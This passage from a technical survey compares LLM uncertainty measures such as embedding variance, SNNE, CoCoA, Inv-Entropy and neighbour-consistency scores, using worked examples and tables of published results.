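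### Thresholds and the worst pair

A penalty can add information to the variance if it is a non-linear function of the cosines. One option counts only the amount by which a pair falls below a threshold *t*:

penalty = average over pairs of max(0, *t* − cos(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ))

Take set A from the earlier example, where four answers are identical and one is perpendicular to them. Six of its ten pairs have a cosine of 1 and four have a cosine of 0. In an invented set C, all ten pairs have a cosine of 0.6. The average cosine is 0.6 in both sets, so both have a variance of 0.40. With *t* = 0.5, the four perpendicular pairs in A each contribute 0.5, for a penalty of 0.20, while C has a penalty of 0. Raising the threshold shrinks the difference:

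| Threshold *t* | Penalty for set A | Penalty for set C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

At *t* = 1, every pair counts in full and the penalty equals SEU. At lower *t*, the penalty also depends on how unevenly the disagreement is distributed. For a set with variance *v*, the smallest possible penalty is max(0, *t* − 1 + *v*), which occurs when all pairs have the same cosine. A penalty above this minimum means some pairs disagree more than others. Adding the variance and the penalty at *t* = 0.5 gives 0.60 for A and 0.40 for C, so the sum distinguishes two sets that the variance alone does not.

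The penalty helps if set A contains one name that differs from the rest and set C contains five wordings of one answer. But if C instead contains five different Prime Ministers' names, an encoder might give each pair a cosine similarity of about 0.6 because they are all politicians' names. C would then be the less reliable set, and a threshold of 0.5 would not penalize any of its pairs.

Minimum similarity is a more extreme option that uses only the least similar pair. One minus the minimum cosine is 1 for set A and 0.4 for set C. This detects a single differing answer, however many others agree, but it gives the same score when one answer in ten differs as when the ten split evenly between the same two answers. The minimum also can't rise as the number of answers grows, so scores from five answers are not comparable with scores from twenty.

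All these penalties assume that agreement between answers indicates confidence. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) made this assumption explicit and tested several versions of it in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*. They found that the assumption often held across eight datasets of question answering, summarisation and database queries, and that their own ways of aggregating similarities could outperform the closest alternatives.

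### Semantic Nearest Neighbor Entropy

Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, start from a problem with longer answers. In their tests Llama-3.1-8B averaged 4.1 words per answer, compared with 2.3 for the older Llama2-7B, and longer answers fell into more groups. The simple version of semantic entropy ignores how far apart the groups are, so ten answers in ten groups always score ln 10, or 2.30. Their alternative, Semantic Nearest Neighbor Entropy (SNNE), needs no groups:

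SNNE = −(1/*n*) Σᵢ log Σⱼ exp(*f*(*a*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ) / τ)

Here *f* is any similarity measure between two answers, and τ is a scale factor. For each answer, the inner sum is the total of its exponentiated similarities to all answers, including itself. Close matches dominate this sum when τ is small, so an answer raises the score most when no other answer resembles it.

When τ is large, the exponential is nearly linear, so SNNE ranks prompts by the average similarity between their answers. If similarity is the cosine between unit-length embeddings, this is the same as ranking by variance. When τ is very small, each answer's inner sum comes almost entirely from its matches with itself and any exact copies. If answer *i* appears *m*ᵢ times, this sum is close to *m*ᵢ × exp(1/τ), so SNNE ranks prompts by the entropy over identical answers.

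With cosine similarity and τ = 1, SNNE is −2.36 for set A and −2.30 for set C, so C is less stable by SNNE, but A is less stable by the thresholded penalty. The two disagree because SNNE gives extra weight to very similar pairs, while the threshold picks out very dissimilar ones. Four of the answers in A have exact copies, and no answer in C has a close match.

SNNE includes semantic entropy as a special case. If *f* equals τ log(1/*n*) for two answers in the same group and minus infinity otherwise, each answer's inner sum is its group's share of the answers, and the formula becomes the simple version of semantic entropy.

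Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman sampled ten answers per question from six models on five sets of questions. For their main results, *f* was ROUGE-L, the word-overlap score, so these are not results for embeddings. The AUROCs, averaged over the five sets, were:

| Model | SNNE | SNNE weighted by answer probability | Simple semantic entropy | Average word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
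| Llama2-13B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

SNNE scores highest throughout, but its focus on close matches may not be the reason. At τ = 100, the formula should rank questions almost exactly by average similarity, yet SNNE's AUROC for Phi-3-mini was 0.834, close to its 0.838 at τ = 1. The baseline that averages word overlap scored 0.75 for the same model. The formula can't explain this gap, so the two implementations probably differ elsewhere, perhaps in how they calculate the overlap.

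Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman compared embeddings with word overlap (ROUGE-L) on summarisation and translation. They used the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), which measures how much the average quality of the remaining outputs improves as the most uncertain ones are discarded. It is 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. On summaries, judged by BERTScore, SNNE reached a PRR of 0.64 with word overlap and 0.56 with embeddings. On translations, both versions reached 0.75.

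### Scoring single answers

SEU and SNNE give one number per prompt, so they can't show which of the answers to trust. Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Uncertainty for Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLMs*, give each answer its own score, called Geometric Suspicion. It combines three terms:

- Local sparsity is the average squared distance from an answer's embedding to its *k* nearest neighbours among the other answers.
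- Distance from consensus is the distance from the answer's embedding to the mean embedding.
- Usage rarity comes from archetypal analysis, which describes each embedding as a mixture of a few extreme points. An answer scores high if its mixture relies on points that the other answers rarely use.

The first two terms overlap. If *k* includes all the other answers, local sparsity equals *n*/(*n* − 1) times the squared distance from consensus, plus the trace. The trace is the same for every answer, so the two terms rank the answers identically. Local sparsity can add information only when *k* is smaller, because it then ignores distant answers. This matters when the answers form two tight groups, since the mean lies between them and may be far from every answer.

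The three terms have different scales, so Phillips and colleagues convert each to a rank before combining them:

*p* = (1 + number of answers that score at least as high) / (*n* + 1)

suspicion = −2 × Σ ln *p*, summed over the three terms

In set A, if all three terms rank the outlier highest, each of its *p* values is 2/6 and its suspicion is 6.59. The other four answers tie, so their *p* values are 1 and their suspicion is 0. The outlier would also score 6.59 if it were only 10 degrees away from the others, because ranks don't reflect the size of the difference. Suspicion can therefore help choose an answer within a set, but it can't show whether the set is unstable.

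Geometric Suspicion combines a term derived from embedding variance with a low-similarity penalty, but only for single answers. SEU, SNNE and the graph-based and probability-based scores below don't add a separate variance term to their penalties.

To test the score, Phillips and colleagues replaced each model's default answer with the sampled answer of lowest suspicion. They used four models and only questions whose samples included both right and wrong answers. The baselines were Degree, which resembles local sparsity, and Eccentricity, which resembles distance from consensus. Averaged over the models, the share of wrong answers fell by these numbers of percentage points:

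| Dataset | Geometric Suspicion | Degree | Eccentricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 3.6 | 4.3 | −3.0 |
| ScienceQA | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| MedicalQA | 7.7 | 6.8 | −1.0 |
| K-QA (medical) | 20.2 | 18.7 | 11.2 |

The overall average gains are 9.2 points for suspicion, 8.8 for Degree and 3.1 for Eccentricity. The 0.4-point difference between suspicion and Degree is small compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of up to 8.6 points on K-QA. Similarity to other answers therefore provides most of the benefit on its own, while distance from the centre sometimes made the choice worse. The gains would be smaller on an unfiltered set of questions, because no method can choose a right answer that the model never sampled.

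In one example, distance from consensus succeeds by luck. One group of samples gave the right answer, "Indonesia", while other groups said the information was missing. A few wrong answers named Brazil or Pakistan. Country names have similar embeddings, so these wrong answers moved the mean embedding closer to "Indonesia" and made the right answer look more typical.

To score a whole set of answers, Phillips and colleagues use Geometric Volume, the logarithm of the volume of the shape whose corners are the extreme points. Across the table's four models and four datasets, its average AUROC was 0.714, compared with 0.696 for semantic entropy and 0.662 for Semantic Volume. They argue that their volume gives a tighter limit on entropy than the slanted box that Semantic Volume measures. However, a box with the same *m* edges as their shape is always *m*! times larger. If the number of extreme points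 is fixed, this factor is the same for every prompt and can't change the AUROC, so the improvement must come from the choice of points.

### Entropies of similarity graphs

Another approach treats the answers as points in a graph and gives each pair a link whose weight is their similarity. Kernel Language Entropy (KLE), a 2024 method, obtains these weights from a classifier for logical implication, which must process every pair of answers. Sankalpana, Vipulanandan and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)*, keep the rest of KLE but calculate the weights from embeddings. Their method has four steps:

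1. Embed each answer together with its question, and set the weight of each link to *w*ᵢⱼ = exp(−‖*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ‖² / (2σ²)).
2. Form the graph Laplacian *L* = *D* − *W*. *W* contains the weights, and *D* is a diagonal matrix with the total weight at each answer.
3. Calculate the heat kernel *K* = exp(−*tL*), with *t* = 0.3. Each entry shows how much heat would flow from one answer to another along the links in a fixed time.
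4. Divide each entry *K*ᵢⱼ by *n*√(*K*ᵢᵢ*K*ⱼⱼ), so that the eigenvalues λᵢ add up to 1, and take their entropy, −Σ λᵢ log λᵢ.

When ten answers are identical, every link has weight 1 and the entropy is 1.30. When ten answers have no links, the entropy is ln 10, or 2.30. The ten answers about Balfour's successor, which split six, three and one among three names, would have an entropy of 2.05 if links had weight 1 between answers that give the same name and 0 between answers that give different names.

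The bandwidth σ works like a soft threshold. For embeddings of length 1, the weight equals exp(−(1 − cosine)/σ²). At σ = 0.1, which Sankalpana and colleagues chose, a pair with a cosine of 0.99 has a weight of 0.37, and a pair with a cosine of 0.95 has one below 0.01. This strict setting makes sense because every text the encoder receives begins with the same question, which raises all the cosines.

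They sampled ten answers per question from six models of about seven billion parameters, using 400 questions from each of five datasets. Over the 30 combinations, the average AUROCs were:

| Measure | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| EGKE | 0.793 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.792 |
| Simple semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| KLE | 0.766 |

EGKE beat KLE in 24 of the 30 combinations, so embeddings worked at least as well as the implication classifier within this formula. EGKE's lead over semantic entropy is negligible, and even that is doubtful because Sankalpana and colleagues chose σ by trying seven values on the datasets used for the final results and keeping the best. At σ = 0.2, the average AUROC was only 0.769. The best value was the smallest they tried, so the search may not have found the optimum.

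The overall averages don't show how results differed by type of question. EGKE scored higher than semantic entropy on SQuAD, averaging 0.747 to 0.736, but lower on the arithmetic problems of SVAMP, averaging 0.802 to 0.827. Embeddings may separate different names better than different numbers.

### Combining dissimilarity with token probability

A dissimilarity score ignores the probabilities that the model gave to its own tokens. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, use both. They begin with the answer *y* that the user will see and compare it with *M* sampled answers:

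dissimilarity = (1/*M*) Σᵢ (1 − *g*(*y*, *y*ᵢ))

CoCoA = *u*(*y*) × dissimilarity

The similarity *g* lies between 0 and 1. The term *u* measures how improbable the answer is under the model, for example as −log of the answer's probability. If that probability is 0.1 and the average dissimilarity is 0.4, CoCoA is 2.30 × 0.4, or 0.92.

Because the formula multiplies the two terms, the score is high only when both are high. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) describes CoCoA in the same way. If every sample matches the answer, the score is 0 however improbable the tokens were, so CoCoA can't detect a stable error. Vashurin and colleagues also tried adding the terms, which worked less well. One difficulty is that −log probability, which has no upper limit, can easily outweigh dissimilarity, which can't exceed 1.

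Replacing the dissimilarity with an average over all pairs of samples made results worse, and Set A suggests why. Suppose the user sees one of Set A's five answers, and all five serve as the samples. The dissimilarity is 0.2 if the user sees one of the four identical answers and 0.8 if the user sees the outlier. The average over pairs is 0.4 in both cases, although the outlier is much more likely to be wrong.

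Vashurin and colleagues tested three models of seven or eight billion parameters on question answering, translation and summarisation. Their similarity came from a model that reads two texts together and outputs a score, so it was not a cosine between embeddings. When each model always chose its most probable next token, the PRRs, averaged over the models, were:

| Measure | Questions | Translation | Summaries |
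|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoA with −log probability | 0.490 | 0.507 | 0.322 |
| −log probability alone | 0.453 | 0.379 | 0.272 |
| Average dissimilarity over all pairs (degree matrix) | 0.437 | 0.320 | 0.140 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.406 | 0.339 | 0.068 |

The improvement over probability alone is largest for translation. The degree-matrix score measures similarity with a classifier for logical implication, so its lower results reflect that choice as well as its different formula.

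The first version of *CoCoA*, the source of these results, calls the multiplication a heuristic. The later NeurIPS 2025 version relates the method to minimum Bayes risk, the principle of choosing the answer with the lowest expected loss relative to the other answers the model might give. If the loss is dissimilarity, the dissimilarity term estimates this expected loss.

A later comparison suggests that probability adds less on short answers. In *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026), an overlapping team, tested six models on six question sets with ten samples per question. The average PRR was 0.421 for dissimilarity alone, 0.434 for CoCoA with −log probability, and 0.441 for a version of CoCoA that divides −log probability by the answer's length. Most of the difference comes from the chat version of Gemma 3 4B, where dissimilarity alone scored 0.206 and the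 two versions of CoCoA scored 0.314 and 0.312. Over the other five models, dissimilarity alone averaged 0.464 and the two versions of CoCoA averaged 0.458 and 0.467.

Changing the set of comparison answers helped about as much. When answers are two to four tokens long, about 30% to 50% of the samples repeat earlier ones. Fadeeva and colleagues replaced random sampling with beam search, which keeps the most probable partial answers at each step and produces ten different candidates. They weighted each candidate's dissimilarity by its probability. This raised the average PRR of dissimilarity alone from 0.421 to 0.449, and that of the length-adjusted CoCoA from 0.441 to 0.456. The benefit almost disappeared for answers of about seven tokens or more, for which samples repeat less often.

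## Variance across paraphrases, perturbations and nearest neighbours

The spread over a neighbour set tests different things depending on the set's members. Paraphrases test whether the answer depends on the wording of the question. Small meaningless changes, such as stray characters, test whether it depends on details a reader would not notice. The closest stored examples test whether the input lies in a region that the collection covers.

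Song, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Inv-Entropy*, give a simplified argument for why spread over neighbours is informative. Suppose the truth is a smooth function *f*\* of a vector, and the model is another function *f̂*. Move the input by small random steps of size σ, but only in directions that leave *f*\* unchanged. The variance of the model's output is then approximately:

Var(*f̂*) / σ² ≈ ‖∇*f̂*‖² sin² θ

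The gradient ∇*f̂* points in the direction in which the model's output rises fastest, and θ is the angle between it and the gradient of the truth. For example, let the truth be *x* and the model be *x* + 0.5*y*. Steps along *y* don't change the truth, but they give the model's output a variance of 0.25σ². The model 2*x* + 7 has no variance along *y*, although it is wrong everywhere except at *x* = −7. The variance therefore measures only one kind of error, which is dependence on something irrelevant.

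### Splitting variance between and within paraphrases

If a model answers several paraphrases several times each, the answers can differ because of the wording or because of the random draw. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, separate the two with the law of total covariance:

Cov(*Y*) = E[Cov(*Y* | θ)] + Cov(E[*Y* | θ])

Here *Y* is the embedding of an answer and θ is now the paraphrase that produced it. E[Cov(*Y* | θ)] is the average covariance among answers to the same paraphrase, and Cov(E[*Y* | θ]) is the covariance of the paraphrases' mean embeddings. Taking the trace of each matrix gives:

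*U*_total = *U*_within + *U*_between

The prompt sensitivity ratio is the share of the variance that lies between paraphrases, with a small constant ε = 0.0001 to avoid division by zero:

ρ = (*U*_between + ε) / (*U*_total + 2ε)

Suppose a model answers two paraphrases of the Balfour question four times each. It names either Campbell-Bannerman or Asquith, and the two names have perpendicular embeddings of length 1. Dividing by the number of answers, so that the parts add up exactly, gives these results for three invented cases:

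| Campbell-Bannerman / Asquith, paraphrase 1 | Campbell-Bannerman / Asquith, paraphrase 2 | Within | Between | Total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 / 1 | 1 / 3 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 / 0 | 0 / 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the middle row, the mean embeddings are (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75). The variance within each paraphrase is one minus the squared length of its mean, or 0.375. Each mean is at a squared distance of 0.125 from the overall mean of (0.5, 0.5), so the variance between paraphrases is 0.125. The total variance is the same in every row because each name appears four times, so only the split between these two parts shows how much the wording matters.

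Cox and colleagues call the within part "aleatoric" uncertainty, which usually means uncertainty due to chance, and the between part "epistemic" uncertainty, which usually means uncertainty due to missing knowledge. These names can be misleading. In the top row, the model may lack the information about who succeeded Balfour, yet the between part is 0 because its answers are distributed the same way for both wordings.

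Even a model that ignores the wording will usually have a ratio above 0, because the averages of a few random answers differ by chance. Cox and colleagues give 1/*n*_s as the baseline, where *n*_s is the number of answers per paraphrase. With plain averages and *n*_p paraphrases, the expected ratio for varied answers is (*n*_p − 1)/(*n*_p*n*_s − 1), which approaches 1/*n*_s as the number of paraphrases grows. For two paraphrases with four answers each, it is 1/7, or 0.14. The ratio of 0.25 in the middle row is therefore weak evidence that wording matters.

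Another way to make this correction, for embeddings of length 1, is to average one minus the cosine over pairs of answers to different paraphrases, then subtract the same average over pairs of answers to the same paraphrase. The difference is −0.17, 0.125 and 1 in the three rows, and it averages 0 for a model that ignores the wording. The variance split can therefore be written as a difference between two low-similarity penalties.

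### Paraphrases or more repeats

Cox and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of answers is more useful when spread over several paraphrases. They took 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and collected 6 or 12 answers per question. For GPT-3.5, the total variance detected wrong answers with these AUROCs, averaged over five runs:

| Paraphrases × answers to each | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
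|---|---|---|
| 1 × 6 | 0.790 | 0.668 |
| 2 × 3 | 0.829 | 0.682 |
| 3 × 2 | 0.843 | 0.689 |
| 6 × 1 | 0.849 | 0.696 |
| 1 × 12 | 0.835 | 0.692 |
| 2 × 6 | 0.850 | 0.702 |
| 3 × 4 | 0.864 | 0.708 |
| 4 × 3 | 0.874 | 0.711 |
| 6 × 2 | 0.864 | 0.720 |

Six answers to six paraphrases worked at least as well as twelve answers to one wording. The benefit isn't limited to embedding variance. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy improved from 0.756 with one paraphrase to 0.803 with six, using six answers in both cases.

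Splitting the variance did not improve error detection. With four paraphrases and three answers to each, the AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.869 for within-paraphrase variance, 0.870 for between-paraphrase variance and 0.874 for total variance. The split is more useful for explaining why a model is unstable than for finding its errors.

Instead of using a text encoder, Cox and colleagues built a graph of the relations between a question's answers and took each answer's coordinates from the eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian. The coordinates therefore depend on which other answers are in the set. The variance formula also works with encoder embeddings, but its AUROC could be different, so these results are little evidence of how well it would perform with them.

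In one comparison, paraphrasing improved the AUROC more than adding irrelevant tokens, changing the system message (the general instructions given to the model before the question) or drawing a random temperature for each answer. Paraphrasing did not reduce accuracy. Random temperatures also improved the AUROC, but the answers became less accurate.

For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the benefit of paraphrasing depended on the model's training. Going from one paraphrase with twelve answers to six with two answers each raised the chat version's AUROC from 0.792 to 0.836 on TriviaQA and from 0.681 to 0.731 on Natural Questions. The base version, which had no training from human feedback, barely changed, going from 0.875 to 0.881 and from 0.778 to 0.779. The chat version also had higher prompt sensitivity ratios:

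| Paraphrases × answers to each | TriviaQA, base | TriviaQA, chat | Natural Questions, base | Natural Questions, chat | Baseline 1/*n*_s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 6 | 0.340 | 0.380 | 0.255 | 0.321 | 0.167 |
| 3 × 4 | 0.380 | 0.407 | 0.320 | 0.365 | 0.250 |
| 4 × 3 | 0.442 | 0.463 | 0.403 | 0.439 | 0.333 |
| 6 × 2 | 0.528 | 0.535 | 0.534 | 0.546 | 0.500 |

Cox and colleagues conclude that training after the base stage may make a model overfit to particular wordings. The constant ε makes the ratios weaker evidence for this than they appear. When all the answers to a question are identical, both variances are 0 and the formula gives ε/2ε, or 0.5, which is three times the baseline for two paraphrases with six answers each. If the figures in the table are averages over questions, every question with identical answers raises them, and a chat model that gives identical answers more often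 will seem more sensitive to wording.

With six paraphrases and two answers each, the baseline is also 0.5, so stable questions can't raise the average above 0.5. In this setup, the chat version leads by only 0.007 and 0.012. The change in AUROC is better evidence that the chat version depends more on wording, because it doesn't depend on ε.

### Comparing similarities between questions and answers

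Paraphrases are rarely exact, and an answer may change because a paraphrase has changed the question. Inv-Entropy, the measure that Song and colleagues propose, takes account of this by using the similarities between the questions as well as those between the answers. It has five steps:

1. Generate several variants of the question. The main tests used nine paraphrases in addition to the original.
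2. Calculate the similarity between every pair of questions, including each question with itself, and divide each row of this matrix by its sum. Call the result *P*_x.
3. Do the same for the answers to get *P*_y.
4. Multiply the matrices. Row *j* of *P*_y*P*_x gives a probability for each question, given answer *j*.
5. Take the diagonal entries *p*ᵢ, which are the probabilities that the answers assign to their own questions, and compute −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ.

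The model answers every question several times. The method picks one answer per question at random, computes the score, and averages the scores over many such draws.

The diagonal entries come from different rows and need not add up to 1, so the score is not an ordinary entropy. A simple case shows how it behaves. Suppose there are ten questions, any two of which have the same similarity, and their answers are either all identical or completely dissimilar:

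| Similarity between questions | Score, identical answers | Score, completely dissimilar answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| 0.8 | 2.30 | 2.57 |
| 0.5 | 2.30 | 3.10 |
| 0 | 2.30 | 0 |

When the questions are perfect paraphrases with a similarity of 1, the score doesn't depend on the answers. As the questions grow less alike, disagreement between the answers raises the score more, but at a similarity of 0 disagreement lowers it.

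Song and colleagues generated question variants with a genetic algorithm, which replaces or deletes words and recombines pieces of sentences. Inv-Entropy had a higher AUROC with these more diverse variants than with ordinary paraphrases. But such edits can change the correct answer, in which case a good model's answer should change too.

With ordinary paraphrases and GPT-3.5, Inv-Entropy had the highest AUROC on all five datasets in the main test, which covered trivia, science, general knowledge and arithmetic. It averaged 0.741, compared with 0.670 for the best earlier method and 0.605 for semantic entropy. Using only one answer per question lowered its average to 0.681. This test used a classifier for logical implication to measure similarity, but the method also worked with cosine similarities from two encoders.

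The size of Inv-Entropy's lead is uncertain because each of its AUROCs has a reported error of 0.04 to 0.06. The results for one baseline, Kernel Language Entropy, also look faulty. It scored between 0.333 and 0.360 on every dataset, far worse than guessing, but averaged 0.766 in the tests by Sankalpana and colleagues. Reversing its scores would give 0.64 to 0.67, so Song and colleagues may have used it with the wrong sign.

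### Related questions with different answers

A neighbour set can also contain questions about related facts. For the Balfour question, these might ask which party Campbell-Bannerman led or when he left office. Embedding variance is of no use here, since the correct answers differ. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, instead measure how often the model answers each question correctly. Their score, Neighbor-Consistency Belief (NCB), is:

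NCB = *p*₀ × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_m)^(1/*m*)

In this formula, *p*₀ is the share of correct answers to the original question, and *p*₁ to *p*_m are the shares for the *m* related questions. If a model always answers the original question correctly and answers four related ones correctly in 100%, 100%, 80% and 20% of samples, its score is 0.16^(1/4), or 0.63. If the model gets even one related question wrong in every sample, its score is 0.

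NCB requires the correct answers, so it can't detect errors on questions without verified answers. It can show which of a model's correct answers are fragile. In a pilot study, Xu and colleagues selected 995 questions that a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered correctly in all 30 samples. Any measure of disagreement in the answers would rate these as completely stable. Adding misleading context to the prompt reduced accuracy from 100% to 33.8%. For example, the model originally named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but named Jacob Palis when the prompt showed other agents agreeing on him.

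In their paper at the 2026 ACL conference on computational linguistics, Xu and colleagues describe this interference as mild. But unanimous support for a wrong answer is arguably strong pressure, and it tests whether a model defers to others as well as how firmly it holds a fact.

For the main tests, Xu and colleagues built a set of 2,000 questions with about eight related facts each. They kept the questions that a model always or almost always answered correctly, and compared the 35% with the highest NCB against the 35% with the lowest. Accuracy after the model saw misleading messages from other agents was:

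| Model | Low NCB | High NCB |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 74.0% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 70.8% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 77.3% | 88.1% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 71.4% | 81.3% |

Facts with consistent neighbours were more robust by about 10 to 12 percentage points. The gap was similar when the misleading text was attributed to documents instead of other agents. These tests used a single piece of interference, and even on the low-NCB questions Qwen3 was far more accurate than in the pilot. The pilot's figure of 33.8% therefore probably reflects heavier pressure.

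### Meaningless changes to the prompt

A paraphrase changes most of the words in a question. An older line of work makes much smaller changes. In *Harmonic LLMs are Trustworthy*, Kersting, Vedala and colleagues (2024) appended one to three random control characters, which are invisible when printed, to the end of a prompt. They did this ten times per question at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from sampling, and embedded each answer with an encoder. Their anharmonicity score is:

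γ = sin(angle between the original answer's embedding and the mean embedding of the ten new answers)

The name comes from harmonic functions, whose value at any point equals the average of their values over a ball around that point. Kersting and colleagues reason that a model with this property changes smoothly and is easier to trust. If the ten new answers match the original, γ is 0.

This score measures how far the average answer moves, not how far the answers spread. Suppose the original embedding points at 0 degrees, five of the new ones at 30 degrees and five at −30. The mean of the new embeddings also points at 0 degrees, so γ is 0 and does not detect the instability. Embedding variance would detect it, since the variance of the new embeddings is 0.25 with division by *n*.

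Four annotators rated ten models' answers to 100 questions from each of three sets, on a scale of 0 to 5. In 23 of the 30 combinations of model and question set, answers with γ below 0.05 had a higher average rating than the answers overall. The improvement was often small, and for web trivia it appeared in only six of the ten models. Kersting and colleagues warn against using γ to compare models, because some good models rephrase their answers more than others.

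In individual cases, γ can be higher for acceptable answers than for wrong ones. GPT-4 gave differently worded but acceptable answers when asked what Martin Cooper is doing now, and γ was 0.268. It gave several different answers to an algebra problem with no determinate solution, all of them wrong, but γ was only 0.151. ChatGPT always answered "Gates" to a riddle about a billionaire former mayor named Bill, so γ was 0, although the correct answer was "Haslam".

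### Nearest neighbours among stored examples

The methods described so far require the model to answer many new prompts. Nearest-neighbour methods instead compare one input's representation with those of stored examples. Park, Julistiono and colleagues (2023), in *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Embedding Models*, compare an input's neighbours across several separately trained models.

They first show why one can't simply measure the variance of the input's embedding across models. Two models may arrange the same examples in the same way but with all directions rotated, which makes the embeddings differ without changing any prediction based on them. The identity of an input's neighbours does not depend on such rotations. With *M* models, their neighbourhood consistency score is:

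NC = (1/*M*²) × Σ_{i<j} Sim(*N*ᵢ, *N*ⱼ)

*N*ᵢ is the set of the *k* stored examples nearest the input according to model *i*. Sim can be the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of examples two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose that, according to one model, the three questions nearest the Balfour question are about the successors of Salisbury, Campbell-Bannerman and Asquith. If another model's set has a question about Balfour's childhood instead of the Asquith question, the sets share two of four distinct questions and their similarity is 0.5.

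A shared neighbour limits how much predictions can vary. Suppose a stored example lies within a distance ε of the input in every model, and predictions for that example have a standard deviation of σ_r across models. If a prediction changes by at most *L* for each unit of distance in the embedding, then:

variance of predictions for the input ≤ (√2 *L*ε + σ_r)²

With *L* = 1, ε = 0.1 and σ_r = 0.05, the variance can't exceed 0.037. The bound is useful only if the neighbour is close and reliable. A larger *k* makes it more likely that the set includes a reliable neighbour, but that neighbour may be farther away.

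Park and colleagues tested the score on image models, using ten models per ensemble, 5,000 stored images and *k* = 100. They measured its rank correlation with the performance of simple classifiers built on the embeddings. When the classification task used the same dataset as the original training, the correlation was positive in all 24 comparisons, ranging from 0.17 to 0.42. Embedding variance across models was a much worse predictor. In 16 of the 24 comparisons, higher variance went with better performance, so treating high variance as a warning would have been misleading.

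Training ten models takes a lot of compute, so Park and colleagues later added a version that copies one model and adds random noise to each copy's weights. Too little noise leaves every copy with the same neighbours, and too much makes the neighbours random, so they choose the amount that makes the scores vary most across a reference set, which requires no labels. This work is mainly of historical interest here, because the experiments described above used images and a language model's answer is not a simple classification.

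### Missing coverage

Neighbours can also be used to look for inputs that resemble nothing the model has learned. In the preprint *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry*, Korun (2026) proposes three types of false answer. The signs of one type, the "coverage gap", are weak similarity to the centre of every cluster of embeddings and high variance in the similarities to nearby points.

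The two signs, low similarity and high variance, can conflict. A point that is equally far from everything has weak similarity to every cluster, but its similarities barely vary. High variance requires some neighbours to be much closer than others, which can also happen at the edge of a well-covered region. Later in the preprint, Korun outlines a detector that uses the density of nearby points instead of variance.

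Korun tested whether clusters exist, but did not test the detector on any set of true and false answers. Korun grouped the vocabulary vectors of 11 models, none with more than 1.5 billion parameters, into 40 clusters each. On average, words were closer to their own cluster's centre (cosine 0.50) than to the others (0.29). These are the fixed vectors that a model looks up before it processes any context, so "Asquith" has the same vector whether it is the right answer or the wrong one.

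### Resampling the stored examples

Every score based on stored examples also depends on which examples are stored. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, measured this dependence for detectors that flag inputs unlike the stored examples. They scored the same input against 200 reference sets, each drawn at random with replacement from the original stored examples, and took the standard deviation of the scores.

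Their detector mainly uses the distance from an input to the average of the nearest class of examples. For this distance, the standard deviation is approximately:

*T* ≈ σ_u / √*n*

Here *n* is the number of stored examples in the class, and σ_u is their standard deviation along the line from the class average to the input. If σ_u is 0.5, *T* is 0.025 with 400 examples and 0.056 with 80. For an input whose score is 0.03 from the threshold, the chance that a new reference set would reverse the detector's decision is about 12% with 400 examples and 30% with 80. The full formula, which adds a term for a second part of the detector, explained 82% to 97% of the variation in the measured instability.

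Scores that indicate an unusual input do not necessarily indicate an unstable verdict. Lee and Kang compared 11 common scores with the measured instability on two large sets of images. Nine of them, including the distance to the *k*-th nearest neighbour, tended to be highest for the inputs whose verdicts changed least. This happened because inputs far from the data tended to lie in directions along which the stored examples varied little, so resampling barely moved the class average in those directions. The other two scores, which estimate how widely the examples spread around a point, rose with instability as expected.

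If the score falls as instability rises, a system that declines to decide on the inputs with the highest scores keeps the verdicts that are most likely to change. In Lee and Kang's tests, declining on those inputs was worse than declining at random. The tests used images, but a nearest-neighbour score for a language model also depends on a finite collection, so one can check it the same way, by resampling the collection and recording how much the score changes.

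## Settings, sample size and thresholds

The score for a question depends on the sampling temperature, the number of answers, and the layer, pooling rule or encoder that turns the answers into vectors, so it can change even when the model's knowledge does not. The right alarm threshold also depends on these choices.

### Temperature and number of answers

At a sampling temperature near 0, the model repeats itself even when it is unsure. At high temperatures, it often picks improbable tokens even when it knows the answer. Both extremes make the spread a poorer guide to what the model knows. Wang and colleagues tested this on Mistral-7B, with these average AUROCs over four datasets:

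| Temperature | Effective rank | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.677 | 0.703 |
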